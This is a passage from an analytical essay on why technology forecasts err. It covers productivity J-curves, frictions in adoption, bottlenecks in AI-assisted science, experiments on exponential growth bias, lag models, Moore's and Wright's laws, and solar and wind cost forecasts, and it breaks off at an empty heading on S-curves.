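Economists calculate the growth of total factor productivity as what remains after they subtract the growth of inputs from the growth of output:

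g(productivity) = g(output) − share of capital × g(capital) − share of labour × g(labour),

where g stands for a growth rate and the shares are each input's share of the value of output. The calculation goes wrong when firms make something that nobody counts. To use a general purpose technology, meaning one that is useful across the economy, keeps improving and leads to other inventions, firms have to redesign their work, retrain people and write software. The results are valuable, but the national accounts record them poorly.

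Imagine a firm in which 100 workers make 100 units of goods a year. It moves ten of them to redesigning its operations, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, although the ten workers are producing something useful. When the redesign is finished, they return to their old jobs and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 22% from its low point. This exaggerates the improvement, because the low point left out the value of the redesign work, and some of the later output is a return on that uncounted investment. The error in measured productivity is negative at first and then positive, following a J-shaped curve. It disappears once the uncounted investment settles at a steady rate.

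Brynjolfsson and his co-authors used the stock market to estimate how much intangible investment goes uncounted. If a firm's market value rises by more than its measured investment, they infer that it also built up intangible assets. With this correction, they estimated that US total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. In the version published in 2021, they attributed the 15.9% to intangible investments connected with computer hardware and software. In 2018, they found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

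These estimates assume that share prices reflect what firms own. Share prices can also rise because investors are too hopeful or because a firm has little competition, and either would make the hidden investment look larger than it was. The correction is also too small to turn slow growth into fast growth, since the gap between the two measures widened by only about 0.3% a year between 2004 and 2017. The J-curve is therefore better evidence that statistics lag behind a new technology than that they miss a boom.

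The effect of any one technology is hard to isolate in official US figures for output per hour outside farming. Growth averaged about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and about 1.3% over the next decade, though computers kept getting better. Since 2023 it has mostly been above 2%. That would fit an early contribution from AI, but output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment of any kind or when the least productive businesses close. A lower figure would not have shown that AI was failing, because firms might have been in the first part of a J-curve. Applied too loosely, that reasoning could turn any disappointing figure into a sign of future growth, so a forecaster who claims there is a J-curve needs separate evidence that firms are retraining people and reorganising their work.

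### One cause or two

In Digitopoly's June 2026 column on Amara's law, the economist Shane Greenstein explains how neglecting the economy could lead technologists to make both errors. They expect too much in the short run because they overlook the economic frictions that slow a technology's adoption, and too little in the long run because they overlook the economic processes that increase its effect.

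Most of the frictions Greenstein describes are mundane. A new product has to get through a buyer's procurement process, work with the buyer's existing systems, and win over employees who have their own routines. Designers usually discover these problems by trial and error. VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, learned that dentists especially liked its coloured overlays because they could show them to patients who were reluctant to have a filling, and a test of the software's accuracy would not have revealed this.

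Digital music illustrates both halves of the argument. The MP3 format made music files small enough to send over the internet, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted them, but there were no suitable licences or ways to pay. When the record industry's revenues fell and the lawsuits began, an observer could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the technology's importance. Over the next twenty years, companies worked out licensing for a newer audio format, opened online shops and then built subscription services. Greenstein argues that nobody could have planned this result, because the necessary knowledge was scattered among many firms and users who were still learning.

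Greenstein and Kurzweil nearly agree about the short term. The frictions Greenstein describes are what Kurzweil calls "necessary details", although they arise in offices and courts, so an engineer's list of missing components would not include them. The two differ about the long term. Kurzweil thought that people expect too little because they ignore exponential growth. In Greenstein's account, people fail to foresee what others will build around the technology, a mistake they could make even if the technology stopped improving.

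If Kurzweil is right, we should expect long-term forecasts of a technology's performance to be too low whenever performance grows exponentially. But Greenstein's explanation applies only to forecasts of a technology's effects.

Greenstein's explanation suggests why long-term forecasts would be inaccurate, but it isn't obvious why neglecting the economy should make them too low. If a friction never went away, a forecaster who overlooked it would be too optimistic at every horizon. The best answer is probably that people count only the uses they can think of, as they did with GPS, which makes their forecasts too pessimistic. But Greenstein's main examples, the internet and digital music, both succeeded, and one would also need to know how many technologies never found the uses people hoped for. Paying attention to the economy doesn't reliably prevent bad forecasts either, since Krugman was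 an economist and still compared the internet to the fax machine.

### Bottlenecks that move

When one part of a process gets faster, another part becomes the bottleneck, and this seems to be happening in science. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined records of how people use Google's AI model Gemini with a survey of 637 scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on more research. Saving seven hours of a 40-hour week would mean doing the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

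In the same survey, about 44% of the scientists said that over the past two years their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. About 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said that it had shrunk. Checking AI's output also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter.

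The size of the problem varies by field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but checking a prediction of what a protein does requires making the protein and testing it in a living system. James Zou, who builds AI research systems at Stanford University, told Hall that automated laboratories are expensive and can do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

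Amdahl's law would predict this pattern, but the survey can't show that research as a whole has gained little. The answers are scientists' own impressions, and the researchers recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. If AI produces ideas twice as fast and laboratories test as many as before, the backlog grows but nobody is worse off. Scientists might even benefit, since they can choose the most promising ideas from a longer list. To find out whether research has gained, one would have to compare the number and value of confirmed results, which the survey did not measure.

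Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Most scientists evidently used the tool for a small part of their work, yet 98% of those who answered a survey expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. They may well be right, since even a modest speed-up would count as an increase. But they had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so few were likely to be sceptics.

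### Bottlenecks that stay

The argument so far assumes that bottlenecks eventually clear, which is not certain. If the steps that take up a fifth of a process's time can never be sped up, the whole process can never run more than five times as fast, however fast the other steps become. A forecaster who expected a tenfold speedup would be too optimistic over any period, and the second half of Kurzweil's claim would be false for that process.

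*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies this objection to research. As AI makes hypotheses almost free, physical tests will probably still cost about as much as they do now unless somebody invests heavily in laboratories. Without that investment, AI would mainly move the backlog "to the laboratory bench".

An economist would reply that people have more reason to remove a bottleneck as everything else improves. Suppose a process has two steps that take equally long. Doubling the speed of the first step makes the whole process about 1.3 times as fast. If a tool has already made the second step 100 times as fast, doubling the speed of the first makes the whole process almost twice as fast. Investors who had ignored the first step may then find it the best place to put their money.

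Kremer gave reasons why that may not be enough. Markets may fail to remove bottlenecks in public goods, such as policing, roads or a reliable electricity supply, because a firm that improved them could not collect most of the benefit. Laws can also stop a firm from working around a bottleneck. When McDonald's opened in Russia, it could not buy good enough beef there and was not allowed to import it. It arranged its own beef production, but a smaller company might have given up.

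Substitutes can make a bottleneck matter less. *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, a paper on why some countries are rich, distinguishes the inputs to production from the goods that people finally buy. A problem with any input can greatly reduce output, and a factory that lacks one part may have to stop. Final goods can more easily replace one another, so a consumer who can't get one form of entertainment can choose another. A technology that transforms only a few products may therefore still have a large effect if people switch to those products.

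Some delays remain even with plenty of money. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and doctors spend five of those years following patients to see who survives, speeding up everything else can at most halve the total. Researchers can shorten the trial by measuring something that changes sooner, such as tumour size, but first they have to show that it predicts survival. For a new kind of drug, that may take another long trial.

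## Why people expect straight-line growth, and when the error changes sign

Omitted steps and overlooked bottlenecks make forecasts too optimistic. Kurzweil argued that people also expect too little of the distant future because they take an "intuitive linear" view, assuming that progress will continue at its current rate. Even people who have lived long enough to notice progress speeding up hold this view, he argued, because recent experience dominates their memories and a short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight. If something stands at 100 and doubles every ten years, it gains 7.2 in the first year and 7.7 in the second, and few people would notice the difference.

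### A century of progress in 25 years

Kurzweil's example came from a panel discussion in which a Nobel Prize winner said that nobody would see self-replicating machines engineered at the scale of molecules for a hundred years. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate, but only at the current rate of progress. He estimated that the rate was doubling every decade, so that much progress would take 25 years.

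The sum works only if each decade counts at the rate it ends with. The first ten years then bring 20 years' worth of progress, the next ten bring 40, and the last five, at eight times the original rate, bring another 40. Counting each period at the rate it begins with gives 10 + 20 + 20, or 50. If the rate rises smoothly, the progress made in T years, measured in years at the starting rate, is

P = (10 / ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1),

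which comes to 67 years' worth after 25 years. A full century's worth takes about 30 years. The same shortcut seems to lie behind Kurzweil's figure of twenty thousand years' worth of progress in the twenty-first century. Closing rates give 20,460, and a smooth rise gives about 14,800. In his favour, he also believed that the doubling time was getting shorter, and a doubling time of about seven and a half years would make his 25 years correct.

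The slip hardly affects his argument, since 30 years is still far less than a hundred. A more serious problem is that nobody can measure a year's worth of progress. Kurzweil based his rate on how quickly one "paradigm shift" follows another, and people can disagree about what counts as one. The 25 years have now passed, and nobody has built the machines the panel was discussing. Progress may not have sped up as much as he thought, or building them may take far more than a century of work at the old rate, in which case both men left out steps.

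### The genome project

Kurzweil's other example has held up better. When scientists began to sequence the human genome, he wrote, critics pointed out that the work would take thousands of years at the speed then possible. Yet the fifteen-year project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

He called the Human Genome Project finished too early. The project formally began in October 1990, and in 2001 it had produced only a draft with many gaps. Its leaders declared the sequence complete in April 2003, about two and a half years ahead of the plan. About 8% of the genome was still missing, and scientists did not fill in most of that until 2022. But he was right that the project beat its schedule, and his arithmetic was correct. A job that would take 3,000 years at its starting speed takes about thirteen if the speed doubles every fourteen months.

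The example is good evidence that extrapolating from a constant speed can go badly wrong, but weaker evidence that forecasters do this. Kurzweil does not name the critics, and the people who planned the project forecast fifteen years, which was only a little too pessimistic. They never intended to do the whole job at 1990 speeds, and their early plans put mapping the genome and improving methods ahead of large-scale sequencing. Money and rivalry also sped up the work, especially after the company Celera announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome itself. Someone who had correctly extrapolated the falling cost of sequencing would still have had to guess how much money and rivalry there would be.

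### How people continue a growing series

Psychologists and economists have tested the intuitive linear view directly, and call it exponential growth bias. In 2009 the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman defined it as a widespread habit of treating exponential growth as if it followed a straight line when judging it by intuition. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (Berg, Lungu and colleagues, 2022) uses their definition in a review of research on epidemics.

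The first well-known experiments were Wagenaar and Sagaria's, in 1975. They showed people a few years of a growing series, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue it by intuition. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the formula that described the answers. If a series grows by a factor of e^b each year and the last number shown is y₀, people's forecast for t years later is roughly

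y₀ × (α × e^(βb))^t.

Here β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account, and α is their general readiness to give large numbers. Someone who made no error would score 1 on both. For most people β was about 0.2 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, and α was 1 or a little more.

The series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) each year and reaches about 22,000 five years later. Someone with a β of 0.2 would predict about 400 with an α of 1, or about 650 with an α of 1.1. A straight-line forecast, which adds the latest yearly increase of 93 five more times, gives 613. The typical answer was therefore about as low as a straight line, although the formula describes people who multiply by too small a factor rather than add a fixed amount. When Wagenaar and Sagaria's subjects worked year by year, they also used the same factor at every step. They seem to have recognized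 that the growth was exponential but underestimated how fast it was.

More data did not improve people's forecasts of exponential growth. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers showed 128 psychology students in Leiden the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw three numbers gave forecasts about three times as high as those who saw seven, and so came closer to the truth. This is probably because people judge growth by the gaps between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when there are more numbers. But the students who saw three numbers were no more sensitive to how fast a series grew, since they gave higher forecasts for every series. If the finding carries over to technology, people who follow a technology through monthly announcements might expect less of it than people who check on it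 every few years.

Stango and Zinman studied the same bias in borrowing. They used a US household survey that asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase over twelve monthly instalments, and what interest rate this implied. People who expect to repay $1,200 tend to think the rate is 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower pays off part of the debt every month and so owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Households that made larger errors borrowed more and saved less, though other differences between the households could explain part of that link.

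In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans to guess the number of Covid-19 cases in the United States on each of the past five days, from 17 to 21 March 2020. Cases were growing exponentially, but the average guesses lay close to a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46%.

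That pattern looks like Kurzweil's claim on a small scale, but these people were estimating the past week, not forecasting. They also did not know how many cases there had been at the start. A straight line that starts too high will be above the true curve for a while and then below it. A forecaster can make the same mistake by overestimating what a technology can do today, but not if they know its present level.

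In another of their studies, Lammers and colleagues did ask people to forecast the number of cases fifteen days later, after telling them the current number and that it was doubling every three days. Half of the participants first estimated the figures at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of people who estimated only the final number. Wagenaar and Sagaria had found no benefit from estimating intermediate figures, but their subjects had to work out the growth rate from the numbers. Intermediate steps may help only if people already know the growth rate.

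### Asking for a date instead of an amount

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than any trait of the person answering. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities about an imaginary outbreak with 974 cases. Some students read that cases were growing by 26% a day, and others read that they were doubling every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Both questions concern the same point on the curve, since the outbreak reaches about a million cases on day 30.

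| How the question described growth | What it asked for | Median answer | Correct answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | cases after 30 days | 15,000 | 999,000 | 90% |
| doubling every 3 days | cases after 30 days | 256,000 | 997,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | days until a million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| doubling every 3 days | days until a million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

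Adding 26% of the original number each day would give about 8,600 cases, so the median answer of 15,000 was closer to straight-line growth than to the correct answer. The students who read about doubling did much better, with a median answer that corresponds to eight doublings instead of the correct ten.

Asking students for a date instead of an amount made them think about the problem differently, or at least more successfully. When growth is fast, an error in an amount always looks larger than the same error in a date, but that can't explain these results. An outbreak that doubles every three days passes 15,000 cases on about day twelve, so an answer of 15,000 for day 30 is wrong by eighteen days, whereas the median answer from students who answered in days was correct.

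Schonger and Sele also asked about a slower outbreak that would take 80 days to reach a million cases. The median answer was 80 days from students who read about doubling times and 90 from students who read about growth rates. This makes it less likely that people chose 30 days just because it is about a month. Timmers and Wagenaar found something similar in the 1970s with a series of falling numbers. Students who estimated when the series would reach a certain level were more accurate than those who predicted its level in 1980.

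The bias also depends on how many doublings lie ahead, and intuition can be good enough over a few. At the slower speed, cases double every eight days, so they grow less than fourteenfold in 30 days. Students who were told the doubling time gave a median estimate of 15,000 cases, slightly more than the true 13,000.

The students' intuition was worst when the speed of growth changed. In the experiment, health measures would slow the outbreak from the faster speed to the slower one and prevent about 985,000 cases. The median estimate was 8,600 among students who read about growth rates and 82,000 among those who read about doubling times. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), a second analysis of the same experiment, found that these estimates were lower than even the students' own answers about the two speeds implied. This suggests that people will underestimate the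 long-term effect of, say, investment that shortens a technology's doubling time.

### Whether experts make the same mistake

The people in these experiments were mostly students and online workers, and they had to answer quickly or without a calculator. A technology expert can use a spreadsheet. An engineer who believes the number of transistors on a chip will double every two years can calculate the next ten years of growth without picturing the curve.

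However, education does not seem to protect people from this bias when they judge by eye. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) showed graphs of imaginary epidemics to students of foreign languages and of computer science in Vilnius. The computer science students were no more accurate than the language students at first, but they improved more after both groups received a short lesson. Earlier research on whether mathematical knowledge reduces the bias has given mixed results.

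The scale of the graph made a large difference. When asked whether cases in a country with a recent outbreak would follow the path of a badly affected country or a mildly affected one, 96% of the students answered correctly with a logarithmic scale, compared with 60% with an ordinary scale. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, an experiment with 122 people, also found that underestimates were largest on ordinary scales. But the students in Vilnius were worse at reading a logarithmic graph, and when they had to predict a number from it, they tended to overestimate rather than underestimate.

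Knowing about the bias does little to protect people from it either. Among Schonger and Sele's students who estimated case numbers at the faster growth rate, most answered too low, yet over 80% said afterwards that most other participants had done so. Participants in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* strongly overestimated how accurate their answers were, even though they were paid for good ones.

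Two differences make it risky to apply these findings to technology forecasts. The first is the number of doublings. Money that earns 5% a year doubles in about fourteen years. Over ten years it grows to 1.63 times the original, and someone who forgets about compound interest would predict 1.5 times. For a quantity that doubles every two years, the same mistake gives a ten-year forecast of 4.5 times, when the true figure is 32. A study of household loans can therefore show that people make the mistake, but not how large it will be in forecasts about computers.

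The other difference is that the experimenters decided what would happen. Timmers and Wagenaar told students to suppose that nothing would stop the trend. Outside the laboratory, fast growth often slows down, and some psychologists think that people underestimate steep trends because they have learned this from experience. So a forecaster may be prudent to give a low answer that would be wrong in an experiment. The experiments make it likely that experts will expect too little when they estimate by eye or think about effects whose doubling time nobody has measured, but they can't show that experts' written forecasts are too low.

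### Adding a lag

Even if everyone drew straight lines, this would not produce the first half of Kurzweil's claim, because the line runs below the true curve from the start, as it did in the internet example. Suppose that a component, such as a sensor, doubles in performance every two years and that its performance today is 1. After t years it will be 2^(t/2). At the moment it is improving at a rate of (ln 2)/2, or 0.347 a year, so a forecaster who assumes that this rate will continue predicts

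1 + 0.347t.

This forecast is 95% of the true value after one year, 48% after five and 14% after ten.

Now suppose that manufacturers need three years to turn each new version of the sensor into a working product. This three-year delay is the lag, and it may come from any of the omitted steps or frictions already described. What users have after t years is the performance that the sensor reached three years earlier, which is

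2^((t − 3)/2).

A forecaster who watches the sensor, leaves out the lag and draws a straight line will first expect too much and later too little.

| Year | What users have | Straight-line forecast | Exponential forecast without the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.04 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 5.66 |
| 6.4 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 9.2 |
| 8 | 5.66 | 3.77 | 16 |
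| 10 | 11.3 | 4.47 | 32 |
| 15 | 64 | 6.20 | 181 |

The straight-line forecast is twice the true figure in year three and less than a tenth of it in year fifteen. The error changes sign after about 6.4 years. With a lag of one year, it would change sign after about 3.1 years, and with a lag of five years, after about 9.1. The sign change always comes after the lag has passed, because at the end of the lag users have only what the sensor could do on the day of the forecast, while the straight-line forecast has already risen above that level.

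The last column shows a forecaster who understands exponential growth perfectly but also leaves out the lag. This forecaster is three years early at every horizon, so the predicted level is always 2.8 times too high and the error never changes sign. Someone who reads Kurzweil and corrects only for exponential growth would therefore predict too much at every horizon, instead of too much at some and too little at others.

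A steady three-year error matters less as the horizon grows. Suppose both forecasters predict when users will have ten times the sensor's present performance. The true answer is 9.6 years, but the exponential forecaster says 6.6 and the straight-line forecaster says 26. For a product that needs only twice the present performance, the true answer is five years, and both say three or less. Up to about the crossing point, learning about exponential growth makes the straight-line forecaster's predictions worse.

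The model needs some of the same conditions as Amdahl's law. The forecaster has to be watching the component, as someone who follows laboratory results would. A forecaster who looked only at finished products and drew a straight line from their rate of improvement would be too pessimistic throughout. The growth also has to last until the crossing point, and whether it does is a separate question from how people perceive growth.

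### How long the optimism lasts

One can also work backwards from the crossing point to the lag. If the doubling time is d and the error changes sign after t years, the lag must be

L = t − d × log₂(1 + t × (ln 2)/d).

Ridley thought that people get an innovation about right at fifteen years. With a two-year doubling time, this would take a lag of almost ten years. Gates's contrast between two years and ten fits any lag from about six months to almost six years, and Licklider's contrast between one year and five fits anything from two months to two years. (This treats Ridley's fifteen years as a forecasting horizon, although he counted them from the appearance of the innovation.)

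Finding that the error changes sign in real forecasts would not confirm the model, because some lag will fit almost any crossing point. A proper test would measure the lag and the doubling time separately, use them to calculate the crossing point, and check whether the forecast error changes sign there.

The crossing also depends on how exactly people misjudge growth, and the experiments suggest that few of them draw perfectly straight lines. In Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula, with α equal to 1, people expect exponential growth with only a share β of the true exponent. The error then changes sign at

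t = L / (1 − β),

whatever the doubling time. If β is 0.2 and the lag is three years, the forecast is too optimistic for less than four years.

The economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff proposed a different description, which Schonger and Sele set out alongside Wagenaar and Sagaria's. In their model, people's expectations are a weighted average of the true curve and a straight line. If a component's performance doubles every two years and reaches users three years late, users always have about 35% of the component's current performance. A forecaster who gives the true curve a weight of more than 35% will therefore overestimate what users will have at every horizon, even though the forecast for the component itself is always too low.

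| How the forecaster sees the component's growth | When optimism turns into pessimism |
|---|---|
| Exponential, with a fifth of the true exponent | year 3.8 |
| Exponential, with half of the true exponent | year 6 |
| Straight line | year 6.4 |
| One fifth true curve, four fifths straight line | year 8.8 |
| Half true curve, half straight line | never |
| True curve | never |

All six forecasters leave out the same three-year lag. Those who misjudge growth the most tend to become pessimistic soonest, and those who partly understand it never become pessimistic. Knowing only that people think linearly is therefore not enough to predict when, or whether, the error will change sign.

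In the Swiss experiment, the median student who read about a growth rate of 26% a day gave an answer that corresponds to a β of about 0.39. For the median student who read about the same growth as doubling every three days, β was about 0.80. If technology forecasters made errors of the same size and left out a three-year lag, they would be too optimistic for about five years in the first case and about fifteen in the second. Describing the same growth in a better way could therefore make forecasters too optimistic for longer. These figures are only illustrative, because they are based on median answers to a single question about a disease.

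### When the quantity is falling

The forecasts discussed so far are about quantities that rise. Many technology forecasts are about costs, which fall, and the habit of drawing straight lines affects those forecasts differently.

Suppose a certain amount of performance costs $100 today and the cost halves every two years. It is now falling at a rate of $34.70 a year. A straight line at that rate reaches zero after 2.9 years, when the true cost is still $37. The straight-line forecast is too optimistic from the first day, and after 2.9 years it gives a negative cost.

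The forecaster could have avoided this by thinking about performance per dollar instead, which doubles every two years. After two years the true cost is $50. A straight line through the cost gives $31, which is too optimistic. A straight line through performance per dollar gives 1.69 times the present figure, or a cost of $59, which is too pessimistic. Both forecasts start from the same facts and assume that today's rate will continue.

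When cost is falling, adding a lag does not make the error change sign. A straight line already forecasts too low a cost. If products reach users three years after the component becomes available, users will pay more than the component's current cost suggests, so leaving out the lag puts the forecast even further below what they pay. Kurzweil's two causes therefore produce his pattern for performance, but both make cost forecasts too optimistic.

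People who judge by eye do not seem to make this mistake. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students at Utrecht short series of falling numbers and asked some of them for the value five years later. About a quarter of these students were as accurate as the correct formula. The median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, far better than the 0.2 for rising series. Most of the students' errors understated the fall, whereas straight lines would have exaggerated it. Forecasts of falling series are probably more accurate because the largest changes happen before the forecast begins, and because the answer cannot go below zero, which limits the error.

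Timmers and Wagenaar hoped to use this to help the public understand growth. One can describe rising prices by how much petrol a dollar buys, a growing population by the land available per person, and a computer's speed by the time it needs for a calculation instead of the number of calculations per second. These inverse measures should help people who rely on intuition, but they could mislead someone who extends the chart with a ruler.

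The choice of unit also affects counts of how often forecasters are too optimistic. Two sets of forecasts for the same technology could show opposite errors if one consisted of straight lines through performance and the other of straight lines through cost.

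## When exponential trends continue and when they stop

A straight-line forecast of the distant future is too low only if growth keeps compounding. If growth stops early enough, the straight line may be nearly right, or even too high, and an exponential forecast will be further off. Kurzweil's claim that people expect too little in the long run therefore depends on how technologies develop as well as on how people think.

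### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use "Moore's law" for any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

p(t) = p₀ × e^(μt).

Here p₀ is the cost at the start and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when the technology improves.

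Wright's law relates cost to experience instead of time. Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, reported in 1936 that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by a constant percentage each time the total number built doubled. If Z is cumulative production (everything made so far) and B is the cost of the first unit, then

p = B × Z^ω,

where ω is negative. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put ω at −0.38 for solar panels, which means that each doubling of cumulative production cut the price by about 23%.

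Moore's law and Wright's law make the same predictions as long as cumulative production grows exponentially. If it grows at a rate r, Wright's law implies that costs fall at a rate μ = ωr, where ω measures how strongly costs fall as cumulative production grows. The cumulative production of solar panels grew at a continuous rate of 0.318 a year, so their price should have fallen at a rate of 0.121 a year, which matches the observed rate.

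Wright's law predicts that the price of solar panels will fall more slowly if production stops growing. If the total number of panels ever made keeps doubling about every 2.2 years, the predicted price after 22 years is 7% of its starting level. If factories instead make the same number of panels every year, the total doubles only three times in 22 years, and the predicted price is still 45% of its starting level. An exponential trend can therefore end without any technical obstacle, because people stop buying more each year. This assumes that production drives costs down, which Lafond and his co-authors stress nobody has established. Lower prices also lead people to buy more.

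### How far ahead to trust a trend

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how well a forecaster would have done by assuming that each technology would keep improving at its recent rate. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t).

Each year the log cost changes by its average amount, μ, plus a random shock, n. Shocks accumulate, so a year of unexpectedly high costs raises the expected cost in every later year. If the shocks have a standard deviation of K, and the forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes, the variance of the error in a forecast τ years ahead is

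K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term comes from future shocks. The τ²/m term arises because any error in estimating the rate μ adds to the forecast error every year. With five past changes (m = 5), the two terms are equal five years ahead, but twenty years ahead the error in μ contributes four times as much variance as the shocks. A longer record of past costs therefore helps most with distant forecasts.

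Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer, and kept the 53 that had clearly improved. Going through each record year by year, they forecast costs up to twenty years ahead using only the previous five yearly changes, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicted, once they allowed for the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next. They chose the strength of that tendency to fit the errors, but a single value worked for all the technologies and horizons. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable.

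Farmer and Lafond found no significant tendency for forecasts up to eleven years ahead to be too optimistic or too pessimistic. Beyond that, technologies improved slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this. People who correct for straight-line thinking by extending an exponential trend may therefore be somewhat too optimistic about the distant future.

Forecasts that extend past trends would probably be more optimistic in practice than Farmer and Lafond's results suggest, because they used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster at the time would not have had the full record. The thirteen technologies Farmer and Lafond dropped included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive.

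They also forecast the price of solar panels in 2030. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, and their formula gives a middle estimate of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. They estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. By late 2024, Chinese factories were selling panels for around $0.10 per watt, although many were losing money because the industry had built too much manufacturing capacity.

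Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 technologies. They gave Wright's law an advantage by supplying the true figures for future production, yet it did only slightly better than Moore's law. Cumulative production is a running total, so it grows more smoothly than yearly production and rises almost steadily with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues had earlier compared six formulas on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), and also found that Wright's law forecast best.

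### Energy costs that fell faster than expected

Recent forecasts of energy costs have mostly been too pessimistic. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared costs in 2019 with what experts had predicted in surveys and what four models based on Moore's or Wright's law would have predicted. It covered nuclear power, solar panels, onshore and offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolyser, a device that makes hydrogen from water. The models' ranges contained the true cost much more often than the experts'. But for five of the six technologies, the middle forecasts were higher than the actual cost, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*.

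The models assume that costs fall exponentially over time or as production grows at a steady rate, so neglect of exponential growth can't explain their errors. Costs fell faster than their past trends suggested, and Meng and her co-authors think this was probably because new policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same change affected several of the technologies at once, and the six results are not independent evidence. The forecasts also looked no more than ten years ahead, the period over which Ridley expects people to be too optimistic. They count against the first half of Kurzweil's claim if ten years is the short term, and support the second half if it is the long term.

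Experts also underestimated how quickly wind power and batteries would get cheaper. Wind costs in 2019 and 2020 were below even the low-cost estimates that experts surveyed in 2015 had given a 10% probability, according to Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory. *Expert Elicitation Survey Predicts 37% to 49% Declines in Wind Energy Costs* reports that when researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half of what the earlier group had predicted. For electric trucks, 1,100 expert forecasts put the price of battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024, according to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*.

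The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir suggested a social reason for such caution. He told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that much in that time. Companies forecasting their own products have an incentive to be optimistic.

### Forecasts of solar power

Forecasts of solar power have been both too low and too high. In 2014 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a scenario with especially high use of renewables, in which solar panels would supply 16% of the world's electricity in 2050. The figure in an earlier version was 11%. Farmer and Lafond compared this scenario with a simple extrapolation. Solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for thirty years, while total energy use had grown much more slowly. If both trends continued, solar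 would supply 20% of all energy in 2027.

In 2025 solar power generated 2,778 of the world's 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity, or 8.7%, according to figures from the research group Ember reported by Argus Media. The IEA's earlier figure of 11% for 2050 now looks far too low. But the exponential forecast was too high. It implied that solar would supply roughly 10% of all energy by 2025. The actual share was about 3.5%, if electricity is about 40% of energy use, as Farmer and Lafond assumed. Solar generation grew by 30% in 2025, its fastest rate in eight years but still well below the old trend. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential path.

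The IEA now expects total solar capacity to grow in almost a straight line. The world added 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). In two scenarios the agency published in 2025, additions average 540 to 650 gigawatts a year until 2035, according to TaiyangNews's *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. The agency has reasons for expecting this. In 2025 it cut its forecast for growth in all renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 gigawatts, mainly because the United States was ending tax incentives early, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook*.

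*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* argues that energy models have systematically underestimated how fast renewables would spread. The new figures may therefore also prove too low. But exponential growth bias would be hard to blame if the forecasters chose a straight line because of what they knew about tax laws and power grids. A scenario that depends on stated policies is also harder to score than a forecast, since the policies may change.

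### S-curves

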